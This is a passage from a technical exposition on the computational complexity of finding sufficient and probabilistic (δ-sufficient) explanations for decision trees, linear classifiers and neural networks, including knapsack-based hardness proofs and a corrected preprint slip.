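For Ana, the search first finds the scores 6 and 5. It then leaves out the 5 and finds 6 and 4, which add up to 10. Without the 5 and the 4, the highest possible total is 6 + 1 = 7, so the search abandons this branch. Next, it leaves out the 6 and finds 5, 4 and 1, which also add up to 10. Ana's approval therefore has three subset-minimal reasons, and the last is longer than the other two because it leaves out her income.

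The order of the features guarantees that every reported reason is subset-minimal. The last feature the search defines has the lowest score of all the defined features, and the total was too low without it. Removing any other defined feature would lower the total by at least as much. The search also never enters a branch that contains no reason, so the time between consecutive reasons is proportional to the number of features. In tests on naive Bayes classifiers, the search never took more than 12 seconds to list a million reasons for a decision.

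### Four questions about a decision

Sufficient reasons are only one way to explain a decision. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal that lets a machine-learning system reject papers, and an editor who has to justify a rejection to an angry author. The editor might say that the paper would have been accepted with a better motivation and two fewer formulas. The editor could also say that the system rejects every paper with more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, or that it accepts only one in 20 papers that cite nothing from the journal.

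The first answer gives the minimum change that would reverse the decision, the second gives a sufficient reason, and the third comes from counting completions. The paper turns these into formal queries and adds one that checks whether a given partial instance is a sufficient reason. Dividing the number of completions with output 1 by the total number of completions gives the probability that a random completion gets output 1.

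The paper covers these questions for three classes of models: free binary decision diagrams, linear classifiers, and neural networks with several layers. A decision tree tests one feature at each node and follows the branch for its value until it reaches a leaf labeled 0 or 1. Free binary decision diagrams are slightly more general because their branches may merge, but no path may test the same feature twice.

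| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short witness, whereas NP requires one for every "yes" answer. For example, one completion with a different output proves that a partial instance is not a sufficient reason. A problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if every "yes" answer has a short witness that an algorithm can check when it may call a solver for NP problems.

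Questions about explanations are computationally hard for neural networks because a network can simulate any logical formula. One unit can compute the "and" of n inputs by adding them up, subtracting n − 1 and replacing a negative result with 0. Another can compute the negation of x as 1 − x. Counting completions therefore includes #SAT as a special case, for example, and checking a sufficient reason includes deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment.

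Counting is easy for decision diagrams because the algorithm can work up from the leaves, computing at each node the share of completions that reach a leaf labeled 1. If the partial instance leaves the node's feature undefined, this share is the average of the shares at the two nodes below. If the feature has a value, the share is the same as at the node that this value leads to. The averages are correct because no path tests a feature twice, so the values of features tested higher up don't restrict the values of those tested below.

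Finding a minimum sufficient reason is still hard, even for decision trees. The proof reduces from the problem of finding a smallest dominating set in a directed graph without cycles, which is NP-hard. A set of vertices is dominating if every vertex outside it has an incoming edge from a vertex in it. The reduction turns each vertex into a feature and numbers the vertices so that every edge leads from a lower number to a higher one.

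The tree tests the features from the highest number down to the lowest and outputs 1 if they are all 1. At the first 0, say at vertex v, it instead tests the vertices with an edge to v and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. For the input in which every feature is 1, the sufficient reasons are exactly the dominating sets. If the defined features form a dominating set, the first 0 can only occur at a vertex outside the set. One of the vertices with an edge to it is in the set and therefore 1, so the output is 1 for every completion. If the defined features do not dominate some vertex v, setting v and all vertices with an edge to it to 0 and everything else to 1 makes the output 0.

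### Where linear classifiers fail

Three of the four queries are easy to answer for linear classifiers because each feature contributes the same number of points whatever the others are. The minimum change, for example, can be found by flipping the features with the highest scores first. Flipping Ana's income would leave 3 points, which is still an approval, but flipping both the income and the payment record would leave −2. The minimum number of changes that reverses the decision is therefore two.

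Counting completions is the exception, and Barceló and colleagues prove this by reduction from #Knapsack, the problem of counting the subsets of given numbers s1, …, sn whose sum is at most a capacity T. The reduction uses the numbers as the classifier's weights and T + 1 as its threshold. An input then gets output 1 exactly when the corresponding subset sums to more than T. If every feature starts undefined, all 2ⁿ inputs are completions, so the number of subsets that fit is 2ⁿ minus the number of completions with output 1.

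With the numbers 6, 3, 2 and 1 and a capacity of 5, this gives the bank's original classifier. It approves nine of the 16 profiles, so 16 − 9 = 7 subsets fit. Counting completions is therefore at least as hard as #Knapsack.

### Ranking models by the complexity of queries

The paper uses these results to make precise the claim that some models are more interpretable than others. One class of models is strictly more interpretable than another with respect to a query if the query belongs to some complexity class for the first and is hard, for the second, for a class that complexity theorists believe is strictly larger. By this definition, decision diagrams are more interpretable than neural networks on all four queries. Linear classifiers are more interpretable than neural networks on three and tie with them on counting.

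Under this definition, whether linear classifiers or trees are more interpretable depends on which explanation one asks for. Minimum sufficient reasons are easier to find for linear classifiers, completions are easier to count for trees, and the other two queries take polynomial time for both.

The comparison also depends on how the weights are written. Writing them in unary makes counting easy for linear classifiers but not for neural networks. Linear classifiers would then no longer tie with neural networks on counting, and they would rank above trees, for which finding minimum sufficient reasons remains hard.

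Ordinary complexity classes cannot separate shallow networks from deep ones, because all the hardness results in the table hold even for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore use parameterised complexity, which treats the number of allowed changes as a small quantity separate from the size of the network. They prove, for instance, that networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 layers with respect to minimum changes. The result assumes that a hierarchy of complexity classes is strict, and it applies only to networks whose weights have a limited number of digits.

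This kind of ranking measures how hard an explanation is to compute, which may have little to do with how hard it is to understand. A two-feature reason is equally readable whether a computer found it in a second or a year. The paper acknowledges that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and it presents the ranking as a formal counterpart to common beliefs without claiming it is the right definition. Its results also concern the worst case, so a typical tree may be much easier to explain than one built from a dominating set problem.

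### Why certainty makes explanations long

A minimum sufficient reason can be too long to be useful, even when an algorithm finds it quickly. A sufficient reason has to hold for every completion, so a single unusual combination of values can force it to include more features. Ordyniak, Rychlicki and Szeider observe in *Computing Probabilistic Explanations for ML Models* that exact explanations are often too large for practical use, even when the models are transparent.

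Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) relaxed the requirement in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. Their "δ-relevant set", also called a δ-sufficient reason, only has to preserve the output with probability at least δ when each undefined feature is independently set to 0 or 1 with equal probability.

Ana's steady income is not a sufficient reason for her approval, because an applicant with a steady income and a missed payment may be rejected. But 27 of the 32 completions with a steady income, about 84%, get the loan. One feature is therefore enough for δ = 0.8, while guaranteeing approval takes two.

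Subercaseaux and colleagues give an example in which the difference is much larger. A linear classifier has 1,000 features and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has a weight of 1,000, and each of the others has a weight of 1. In the input x, every feature is 1, so the weighted sum is 1,999 and the classifier outputs 1.

Every sufficient reason for x must include the first feature, because the other 999 cannot reach 1250 alone. It must also include at least 250 of the others to reach 1250 in the least favourable completion. A minimum sufficient reason therefore has 251 features. There are more than 10²⁴² such reasons, because any 250 of the 999 small features will do, and the classifier provides no basis for choosing among them.

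If only the first feature is defined, the output is 1 when at least 250 of the remaining 999 features are 1. In a random completion, an average of 499.5 of them are 1, with a standard deviation of about 16, so the number of 1s would have to fall more than 15 standard deviations below the average to change the output. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables, the probability of this is less than 10⁻⁵⁴.

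The first feature alone is therefore a δ-sufficient reason for δ = 0.999999, and for values much closer to 1. No other single feature is, because if the first feature is undefined, it is 0 in half of the completions, and the classifier outputs 0 for all of these. The relaxation shortens the explanation from 251 features to one and removes the arbitrary choice among the small features.

This guarantee assumes that the undefined features are independent coin tosses. If the small features were usually 0 together in real data, many real inputs with the first feature equal to 1 would get output 0, and the short explanation would be misleading. A reason that holds for every input does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on the distribution.

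### Two sources of difficulty

The most direct way to find a minimum δ-sufficient reason is to go through the partial instances of x from smallest to largest and compute the probability for each one. Both steps can be hard, because with d features there are 2ᵈ partial instances, and each probability requires counting up to 2ᵈ completions.

In work published in a journal in 2021, Wäldchen and colleagues studied general classifiers represented as Boolean circuits, which neural networks can simulate, and found both difficulties. They proved that deciding whether a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete for every fixed δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1. NP^PP contains the problems with short witnesses that an algorithm can check in polynomial time with the help of a solver for PP, the yes/no counterpart of counting. The "NP" comes from searching for a subset of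 features and the "PP" from checking its probability.

With δ = 1, checking a subset is only coNP-complete, because a single completion with a different output refutes it. This is why the problem for neural networks in the table above is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Any smaller δ allows some exceptions, so checking a subset requires counting them.

The hardness proof starts from E-Maj-Sat, the problem of deciding whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that more than half of the assignments to the other variables satisfy it. An explanation allows less freedom, because it cannot choose between 0 and 1 for a feature. It can only give the feature its value in x or leave it undefined.

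The reduction restores the choice by giving each of the k variables a twin. In the input x, each variable is 0 and its twin is 1, so defining the variable stands for choosing 0 and defining the twin stands for choosing 1. If any variable differs from its twin in a completion, an additional random bit determines whether the output is flipped. These completions therefore get output 1 exactly half of the time, so the majority depends only on the completions in which every variable equals its twin. In those completions, the variables have the chosen values. Further steps replace the bound of one half with δ and keep the explanation from using other features.

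### Sampling helps with counting but not with the search

The hard cases for counting are those where the probability is extremely close to δ. If an algorithm only has to distinguish probabilities of at least δ from probabilities of at most δ − γ, for some fixed gap γ, it can draw random completions and count how many get the right output. Wäldchen and colleagues show that this lowers the complexity from NP^PP to NP^BPP, where BPP is the class of yes/no problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error.

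The search remains hard even with this gap. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason to within a factor of d^(1−α), for any α > 0. Returning all d features gives a reason at most d times as large as the smallest, so this result rules out nearly every improvement on that factor.

Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, explains the idea behind this result. The construction replaces each variable in a logical formula with the "and" of, say, 20 new features, all of which are 1 in the input. The variable is 1 if an explanation defines all 20 features, and 0 in all but about one in a million completions if it defines none of them. Any assignment to the variables therefore corresponds to an explanation that produces it with high probability. If the formula is satisfiable, some explanation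 makes it true for nearly all completions, whereas an unsatisfiable formula is false for every completion of every explanation.

The second step adds a very long list of padding features and a rule that the output is also 1 whenever all of them are 1. If the formula is satisfiable, an explanation can leave all the padding undefined and remain short. If it is unsatisfiable, the output is 1 only when every padding feature is 1, and each one left undefined halves the probability of that output. To reach a probability of even 10%, an explanation can leave at most three padding features undefined. The smallest reason therefore contains either a tiny fraction of the features or nearly all of them, so an algorithm that estimated its size even roughly would solve the satisfiability problem.

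### Decision trees: easy to count, hard to search

For decision trees, the probability of a partial instance is easy to compute from the leaves upwards. But Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) proved in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that, for every fixed δ greater than 0 and up to 1, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum δ-sufficient reason for every tree and input unless P = NP. The corresponding yes/no problem is in NP because the probability is easy to check, so it is much easier than the same problem for general classifiers.

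Trees have no equivalent of the feature score, because the effect of defining a feature depends on which others are defined. A test deep in the tree matters only if the tests above lead to it. Subercaseaux and colleagues note that even if we knew the smallest reason had exactly k features, there would be no obvious better way to find it than trying every set of k features. With 100 features and k = 9, there are nearly two trillion such sets.

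Settling for a subset-minimal reason does not make the problem easier either, which was the more surprising result. For δ = 1, one can start with the full input and remove features one at a time, as long as the rest is still a sufficient reason. When no single feature can be removed, the result is subset-minimal. This works because defining more features only rules out completions, so every partial instance of x that contains a sufficient reason is also a sufficient reason.

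When a reason only has to hold with a given probability, defining another feature may lower that probability, because it may remove a larger share of the favourable completions than of the unfavourable ones. Arenas and colleagues give the example of a tree over three features and the input (1, 1, 1). The output is 0 if exactly one feature is 0 and 1 otherwise. Five of the eight inputs get output 1, so the partial instance with no defined features is a δ-sufficient reason for δ = 5/8. The full input is also one, since its probability is 1. But if only one or two of the features are defined, exactly half of the completions get output 1, which is less than 5/8.

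An algorithm that removes features one at a time would stop at the full input, because removing any single feature breaks the guarantee. It would return three features when none are necessary. Arenas and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm avoids this problem for all trees, inputs and values of δ, unless P = NP. This confirmed a conjecture that Izza and colleagues made in 2021.

The problem disappears when the explanation covers the classifier's average behaviour instead of a single decision. *Unifying Formal Explanations* considers the probability that two random inputs get the same output if they agree on a given set of features. If a fraction p of the completions of a partial instance gets output 1, two random completions agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing one more feature splits p into two values whose average is p, and because the formula is convex, the average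 agreement never decreases. Removing features one at a time therefore works again, and subset-minimal explanations of this kind can be found in polynomial time for trees.

Arenas and colleagues also found restrictions that make individual decisions of a tree easy to explain. One restriction sets a constant limit on how many features the tree may test both below any given node and elsewhere in the tree. Under this limit, an algorithm can find minimum and subset-minimal δ-sufficient reasons in polynomial time. Another restriction is monotonicity, which means that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. Subset-minimal reasons are easy to find for monotone trees, and for any other monotone models whose completions are easy to count. Linear classifiers without negative weights are monotone, but their completions are not easy to count.

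For trees without such restrictions, the group translated the problem into logical formulas and gave them to SAT solvers, programs that search for variable values that make a formula true. The solvers found explanations in practical cases, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

### Approximate answers for trees

Exact answers are out of reach, and Kozachinskiy proved that finding a reason only somewhat longer than necessary is as hard for trees as for general classifiers. The proof assumes that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem in quasi-polynomial time, which means in roughly n^(log n) steps or a similar bound. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Under it, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish trees with n features for which n^0.1 features secure the output with probability 0.9 from trees for which even a probability of 0.1 requires at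 least n − n^0.1 features. The same holds for every other ε > 0 in place of 0.1, with 1 − ε in place of 0.9.

It is easy to tell whether a decision tree ever outputs 1, so the construction for general classifiers does not work for decision trees. Kozachinskiy starts from a variant of satisfiability in which an assignment satisfies a clause only if it sets exactly one of the clause's variables to 1. For clauses of a suitable length, it is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which some assignment satisfies every clause from instances in which no assignment satisfies more than half of the clauses.

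The tree first tests a few features whose values select a clause, and then tests the clause's variables and one additional feature z. It outputs 1 if exactly one of the clause's variables is 0, or if all of them are 1 and z is 0. Suppose that an explanation can only set features to 1 or leave them undefined. If it leaves z and exactly one of the variables undefined, that variable is 0 with probability 1/2, and it is 1 while z is 0 with probability 1/4, so the tree outputs 1 with probability 3/4. Every other choice gives at most 5/8. For example, if z and two variables are undefined, the probability is 1/2 that exactly one of the two is 0 and 1/8 that both are 1 and z is 0.

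The best explanation therefore leaves exactly one variable of each clause undefined, and it can do this for all clauses only if some assignment satisfies them all. Whether such an assignment exists makes only a small difference to the overall probability at first. The final tree runs many independent copies of the test and outputs 1 if enough of them succeed, which pushes the probability close to 1 in one case and close to 0 in the other. The padding features then turn the difference in probability into a difference in size. Running the copies one after another makes the tree quasi-polynomially large, so the proof needs the stronger assumption.

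Kozachinskiy joined the earlier group for the journal version of the work on trees (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025), which covers both the hardness of computing exact answers and results on approximation.

Linear classifiers have the opposite problem. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved in 2025 that choosing features by their scores remains the best strategy when the reason only has to hold with probability δ, so it is easy to decide which features to include. But computing the probability for a single partial instance is #P-hard. This does not by itself make the smallest reason hard to find, because an algorithm might find how many features are necessary without computing any of the probabilities exactly.

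## 2025: the reduction from counting knapsack solutions to the smallest explanation

In a paper published in April 2025, Subercaseaux and colleagues showed that, unless FP = #P, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the number of features in a minimum δ-sufficient reason for every linear classifier, every input and every δ between 0 and 1. They proved this by showing that such an algorithm could be used to count knapsack solutions. The algorithm returns only a number between 0 and the number of features, but each choice of δ tests whether some probability is at least δ, and these tests are enough to find the count.

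This is Proposition 1 in the preprint and Proposition 2 in the conference proceedings. Subercaseaux and colleagues call it easy to show, given that completions are hard to count. In a footnote, they credit Izza and colleagues with a similar but more general observation, which did not include a hardness result for linear classifiers.

### The proof

A knapsack instance consists of whole numbers s1, …, sn and a capacity T, and K is the number of subsets that fit within T. The corresponding linear classifier has weights −s1, …, −sn and threshold −T. Each input z represents the subset of numbers whose features are 1. The classifier outputs 1 if −(s1z1 + … + snzn) ≥ −T, which is the same as s1z1 + … + snzn ≤ T, so it outputs 1 for exactly the subsets that fit.

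The input to explain has every feature set to 0. It represents the empty knapsack, so its output is 1. All 2ⁿ inputs are completions of the partial instance with no defined features, so a random completion of that instance has output 1 with probability K/2ⁿ.

For any whole number m from 1 to 2ⁿ, set δ = m/2ⁿ. The empty partial instance is a δ-sufficient reason if K/2ⁿ ≥ m/2ⁿ, and no other partial instance has size 0. Hence

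the minimum δ-sufficient reason has size 0 exactly when K ≥ m.

Since K is between 1 and 2ⁿ, a binary search over m finds it with n questions. The classifier and the input stay the same, and only δ changes. Each δ is a fraction with about n binary digits, so each question can be written down in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for the size of the smallest reason would therefore solve #Knapsack in polynomial time. Because #Knapsack is #P-complete, this would imply FP = #P.

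For the numbers 3, 5 and 6 and a capacity of 8, the weights are −3, −5 and −6 and the threshold is −8. Five of the eight subsets fit, so the empty partial instance has probability 5/8. The binary search goes as follows.

| Question | δ | Size of the smallest reason | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do at least 5 subsets fit? | 5/8 | 0 | K ≥ 5 |
| Do at least 7 subsets fit? | 7/8 | 1 | K < 7 |
| Do at least 6 subsets fit? | 6/8 | 1 | K < 6 |

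The count is therefore 5. In the last two rows, the smallest reason is the feature for the number 6 alone. If the 6 is left out of the knapsack, any combination of the 3 and the 5 fits, so the output is certain.

The converse is also true, so the smallest δ-sufficient reason for a linear classifier can be found in polynomial time exactly when FP = #P. Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that, for any given size, the features with the highest scores make the best reason. With d features, this leaves only d + 1 partial instances to consider, and counting the completions of each shows which is the smallest δ-sufficient reason. If FP = #P, this procedure takes polynomial time.

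### A slip in the first preprint

The proceedings version states the proposition without proof and refers readers to an extended version online. The appendix of the first preprint contains a proof, but one step is wrong.

That proof uses the positive weights s1, …, sn, the threshold T + 1 and the input in which every feature is 1. Barceló and colleagues had used the same weights and threshold to show that counting completions is hard. This classifier outputs 1 when a subset is too heavy. To relate these subsets to the ones that fit, the appendix states that the complement of every subset that fits is too heavy, and concludes that a random input gets output 1 with probability K/2ⁿ.

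The numbers 3, 5 and 6 with a capacity of 8 are a counterexample. The subset 3 + 5 fits, and so does its complement, 6. Only three subsets are too heavy (3 + 6, 5 + 6 and all three numbers together), so the probability is 3/8 instead of 5/8. In general it is 1 − K/2ⁿ, which equals K/2ⁿ only if exactly half the subsets fit. Barceló and colleagues subtracted the number of completions from 2ⁿ, but the appendix omits this step.

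The proposition is still true, and changing the threshold to S − T, where S is the sum of all the numbers, repairs the proof. A subset reaches this threshold exactly when the numbers left out of it add up to at most T, so the subsets that reach it correspond one-to-one to the subsets that fit. In the example the threshold becomes 6, and five subsets reach it: 6, 3 + 5, 3 + 6, 5 + 6 and 3 + 5 + 6. Alternatively, one can keep the classifier as printed, use the binary search to find the number of heavy subsets, and subtract that number from 2ⁿ.

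### Subset-minimal reasons are as hard to find

The published result concerns minimum reasons, but short derivations from the same construction give several more results. The first is that finding a subset-minimal reason is also hard.

We use the classifier from the proof and δ = m/2ⁿ again. If K ≥ m, the empty partial instance is a δ-sufficient reason. Every other reason contains it, so no other reason is subset-minimal. If K < m, the empty partial instance is not a δ-sufficient reason, so every subset-minimal reason has at least one feature. We can therefore tell whether K ≥ m from any subset-minimal reason that an algorithm returns, and we can determine K with n calls to the algorithm.

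Subset-minimal reasons are also hard to find for decision trees, but there it is because defining one more feature can lower the probability. For the knapsack classifier, they are hard to find even though the probabilities are monotone. Defining a feature as 0 removes a number from the list, and at least half of all solutions leave out any given number, so the share of subsets that fit never falls.

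Arenas and colleagues showed that subset-minimal δ-sufficient reasons are easy to find for monotone models whose completions are easy to count. The repaired version of the preprint's proof, with positive weights and threshold S − T, uses a monotone model whose completions are hard to count. Monotonicity alone is therefore not enough to make these reasons easy to find, unless FP = #P.

In a linear classifier, some features may have negative scores, and defining such a feature can lower the probability. Removing features one at a time still works, because Subercaseaux and colleagues proved that a δ-sufficient reason for a linear classifier is subset-minimal if it stops being δ-sufficient whenever any single feature is removed.

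To see why, suppose that such a reason y contained a smaller reason, and let y* be the largest reason properly contained in y. The two differ by at least two features, because y stops being a reason if any single feature is removed. Consider any feature in y but not in y*.

- If its score is zero or positive, adding it to y* does not lower the probability. This gives a larger reason that is still properly contained in y, which contradicts the choice of y*.
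- If its score is negative, removing it from y does not lower the probability, so y could lose a single feature after all.

The argument holds whenever the features are independent, even if some are more likely to be 1 than others. An algorithm that could exactly compare probabilities with δ would therefore find a subset-minimal reason by simple deletion, so the comparisons are the only hard step.

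### A fixed limit on the size does not help

The proof shows that it is hard to decide whether a reason with no features exists. A small addition extends this result to reasons of any other size k.

The reduction adds k heavy features to the knapsack classifier, each with a weight W larger than T, and raises the threshold to kW − T. In the input to explain, the heavy features are 1 and the others are 0. If any heavy feature is 0, the weighted sum is at most (k − 1)W, which is below the threshold. The output is therefore 1 exactly when all heavy features are 1 and the chosen numbers fit in the knapsack.

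A partial instance that defines only the k heavy features has probability K/2ⁿ, as before. No other choice of at most k features gives a higher probability. Suppose that a choice leaves j ≥ 1 heavy features undefined. It can then define at most j of the numbers. Let i ≤ j be how many it defines, all as 0. The undefined heavy features are all 1 with probability 1/2ʲ. Of the 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ subsets of the remaining numbers, K′ fit, and K′ ≤ K because each is also a subset of the full list. The probability is K′/2ⁿ⁺ʲ⁻ⁱ, which is at most K/2ⁿ. For δ = m/2ⁿ, a reason with at most k features therefore exists exactly when K ≥ m.

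For k = 1 and the same numbers as before, we can choose W = 15. The weights are then 15, −3, −5 and −6, the threshold is 15 − 8 = 7, and the input is (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Defined feature | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 5/16 |
| Weight 15 | 5/8 |
| Weight −3 | 3/8 |
| Weight −5 | 3/8 |
| Weight −6 | 1/2 |

A reason with one feature exists if δ is at most 5/8, which is again the share of subsets that fit.

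A fixed limit on the size usually makes a search problem easier, at least in principle. With d features there are fewer than (d + 1)⁹ sets of at most nine, so for a decision tree an algorithm can check them all in polynomial time, although the exponent makes this slow. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* lists a milder hardness result for monotone neural networks, where finding a minimum sufficient reason is W[2]-hard in its size k. This roughly means that the exponent has to grow with k. For a linear classifier, the problem stays as hard with a limit of nine features, or even zero, because a single check already requires solving a counting problem.

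The hard cases concern a difference of just one feature. Suppose that δ is (K + 1)/2ⁿ, so that the k heavy features narrowly fail. Also defining the feature of the largest number, s, is always enough. This raises the probability by 1/2ⁿ for each subset without s that fits but becomes too heavy when s is added. At least one such subset exists. To find one, take a subset with the fewest numbers among those that do not fit, and remove s, or any number if s is not in it. The remaining subset fits, but adding s makes it at least as heavy as the original.

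The minimum size is therefore k for δ = K/2ⁿ and k + 1 for δ = (K + 1)/2ⁿ. An algorithm that may return a reason with one feature too many could give the same answer for both, so this proof does not rule out such an algorithm.

### The yes/no problem is PP-complete

The yes/no version of the problem is to decide, given a linear classifier, an input x, a probability δ and a size k, whether x has a δ-sufficient reason with at most k features. Since feature selection is easy, we can say exactly how hard this version is.

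This question belongs to PP, the class of problems of deciding whether at least a given share of candidates are solutions. An algorithm can fix the k features with the highest scores to their values in x, choose the other features at random, and accept if the classifier gives the result the same output as x. The probability of acceptance is at least δ exactly when the answer is yes. The biased-coin argument of Haase and Kiefer, described earlier, changes this threshold from δ to one half, as the definition of PP requires.

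The knapsack construction proves hardness by reducing the question of whether at least m subsets fit in the knapsack to a single question about explanations. Complexity theorists call the knapsack question the Kth largest subset problem. Garey and Johnson's catalogue of NP-complete problems listed it as NP-hard but left open whether it is in NP. Haase and Kiefer proved that it is PP-complete, so it is very unlikely to be in NP.

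Their argument for this last point uses Toda's theorem, which states that a solver for PP can answer every question in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. The hierarchy is a sequence of ever larger classes that begins with P, NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ. If a PP-complete problem belonged to NP, a solver for NP would be enough for the whole hierarchy, which most complexity theorists do not believe.

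The same consequence would follow if δ-sufficient reasons for linear classifiers always had short proofs. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that two facts are enough to produce the decision with probability δ. Unless the hierarchy collapses, the bank cannot always attach a short proof that the applicant can check in polynomial time. If a reason holds with certainty, the applicant can check it by testing only the least favourable completion.

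Haase and Kiefer's hardness proof needs many questions. It starts from the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. It translates the formula into a subset sum problem, uses binary search to find two knapsack counts, and subtracts one from the other. At the time, nobody knew whether a single question could be enough, even to prove the problem NP-hard. A single question is enough for linear classifiers, whose weights may repeat, because of what happens when the capacity is exactly half the total.

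To see this, pair each subset with its complement. The two sums add up to the total, so at least one of them is at most half. Both fit only if both are exactly half, which is to say that the pair splits the numbers evenly. With n numbers there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ pairs, and therefore

K = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + the number of even splits.

For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with a capacity of 3 have five solutions. One of the four pairs, 3 against 1 + 2, is an even split.

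The reduction from #3SAT to #Knapsack has this form. Its last step adds the number b = |S − 2T|, which makes the capacity half the new total. In the earlier example, a formula with seven satisfying assignments produced nine numbers and a count of 256 + 7 = 263.

The formula has at least m satisfying assignments exactly when the smallest reason has size 0 for δ = 1/2 + m/2ⁿ, where n is how many numbers there are, including b. To test whether more than half of the formula's eight assignments satisfy it, we set m = 5, which gives δ = 261/512, or about 0.510. The answer is yes, because 263 is at least 261. To test whether any assignment does, we set m = 1, which gives δ = 257/512, or about 0.502.

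The problem is therefore PP-complete even under reductions that make one query and return its answer unchanged. This is consistent with the earlier observation that a yes/no problem can be #P-hard only under reductions that may make several queries, because one query is enough to decide whether a count reaches a given bound, but computing the count itself takes many.

### Round values of δ

These proofs use unusual values of δ, such as 257/512, but a person who wants an explanation would probably choose a round one. This makes no difference for circuits and decision trees, because the hardness results described earlier hold at fixed values such as 1/2 or 3/4. The value of δ matters more for linear classifiers.

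Suppose δ is exactly 1/2, and consider the knapsack classifier and the empty partial instance. If the capacity is at least half the total, at least one subset of every complementary pair fits, so the probability is at least 1/2 and the answer is yes. If the capacity is less than half the total, at most one subset of each pair fits, so the probability reaches 1/2 only if exactly one subset of every pair fits.

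A single pair of this kind proves that the answer is no, so the question belongs to coNP. The same pairing works for the undefined features of any partial instance, for every linear classifier and every size limit. At δ = 1/2, the problem is therefore not #P-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

The problem is still not easy. Suppose the total is even and the capacity is one less than half of it. When a subset and its complement have unequal sums, the lighter one fits and the heavier one does not. When their sums are equal, neither fits. The probability is therefore 1/2 if the numbers have no even split and less than 1/2 if they do. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 split evenly into 3 and 1 + 2, so only three of their eight subsets fit a capacity of 2. The numbers 1, 2 and 5 have no even split, so exactly four of their eight subsets fit a capacity of 3.

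Deciding whether an even split exists is NP-complete, since adding b turns any subset sum problem into an even-split problem. So even for δ = 1/2, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the size of the smallest reason unless P = NP.

To extend this to δ = 3/4, we add one number to the list. If the original numbers sum to S and the capacity is T, the new number is S − T and the capacity rises to S. Every subset without the new number then fits, and a subset with it fits exactly when its other numbers sum to at most T. The new probability is 1/2 plus half the old one, so it reaches 3/4 exactly when the old one reaches 1/2. Repeating the step gives 7/8, then 15/16, and so on. This argument shows only that the problem is hard for these values of δ if P ≠ NP. Neither it nor the published proof settles whether the problem is #P-hard for linear classifiers at any fixed δ.

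### Hard to count, easy to choose

With the result for linear classifiers, the complexity of the yes/no problem is known for three kinds of model. The complexity depends on whether choosing the features is hard, checking the probability is hard, or both.

| Model | Choosing the features | Checking the probability | Yes/no problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Hard | Polynomial | NP-complete |
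| Linear classifiers | Polynomial | PP-complete | PP-complete |
| Boolean circuits | Hard | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete |

This changes the ranking of models by the complexity of their explanations, which Barceló and colleagues introduced as a measure of interpretability. Linear classifiers rank above decision trees when a reason must hold with certainty, but below them when it must hold only with probability δ, because PP contains NP and complexity theorists believe that it is strictly larger. The ranking is little evidence of which model a person would find easier to understand, but the reversal shows that it depends on a seemingly minor change in the definition of an explanation.

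Counting is the only hard part of finding the smallest reason for a linear classifier's decision, so the whole problem is easy when counting is easy. This is the case when the weights are whole numbers with few digits. If the pseudo-polynomial algorithm for #Knapsack adds the features from the lowest score to the highest, each row of its table describes one of the relevant partial instances, so one table is enough for all of them.

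The earlier table for 3, 5 and 6 was already in this order. For a capacity of 8, its last column contains the counts 1, 2, 4 and 5, out of 1, 2, 4 and 8 subsets. From the bottom up, these give a probability of 5/8 with no defined features and a probability of 1 with one, two or three. The smallest reason therefore has size 0 for δ up to 5/8 and size 1 for any larger δ.

This shortcut doesn't help with the classifiers in the hardness proof, because their weights are enormous. A formula with 50 variables and 200 clauses leads to a classifier with 501 features, counting the one for b, and weights of up to about 250 digits. The values of δ have to be just as precise. To tell whether the formula is satisfiable, the algorithm must distinguish a probability of exactly 1/2 from one that may be larger by only 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. When δ = 1/2, δ has only one binary digit, but the proof still relies on equally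 small differences, because a single even split lowers the probability by just 1/2ⁿ. As Subercaseaux and colleagues point out, the probability is hard to compute only when the error must be as small as about 2⁻ᵈ for d features.

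## 2025: an efficient algorithm once the probability need not be exact

Subercaseaux and colleagues doubt that anyone who needs an explanation cares about differences in probability as small as 2⁻ᵈ, so they relax the problem in the same paper. They imagine a bank customer who wants a 0.95-sufficient reason for a rejected loan application, meaning that the bank would also reject 95% of applicants who share the listed features. They expect the customer would not mind if the true figure were 94.9997%, but would mind a longer explanation.

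The relaxation gives the algorithm a tolerance ε and lets it return a minimum δ*-sufficient reason for any δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε. The reason must be as short as possible for that δ*, but it need not be the shortest for δ itself.

The range for δ* can be set below or above δ to suit the user. A customer who wants a short explanation can ask for a δ* between δ − ε and δ. The reason is then no longer than the minimum δ-sufficient reason, and its probability is at most ε below δ. A bank that could face legal trouble for overstating a guarantee can ask for a δ* between δ and δ + ε, so that the probability is always at least δ.

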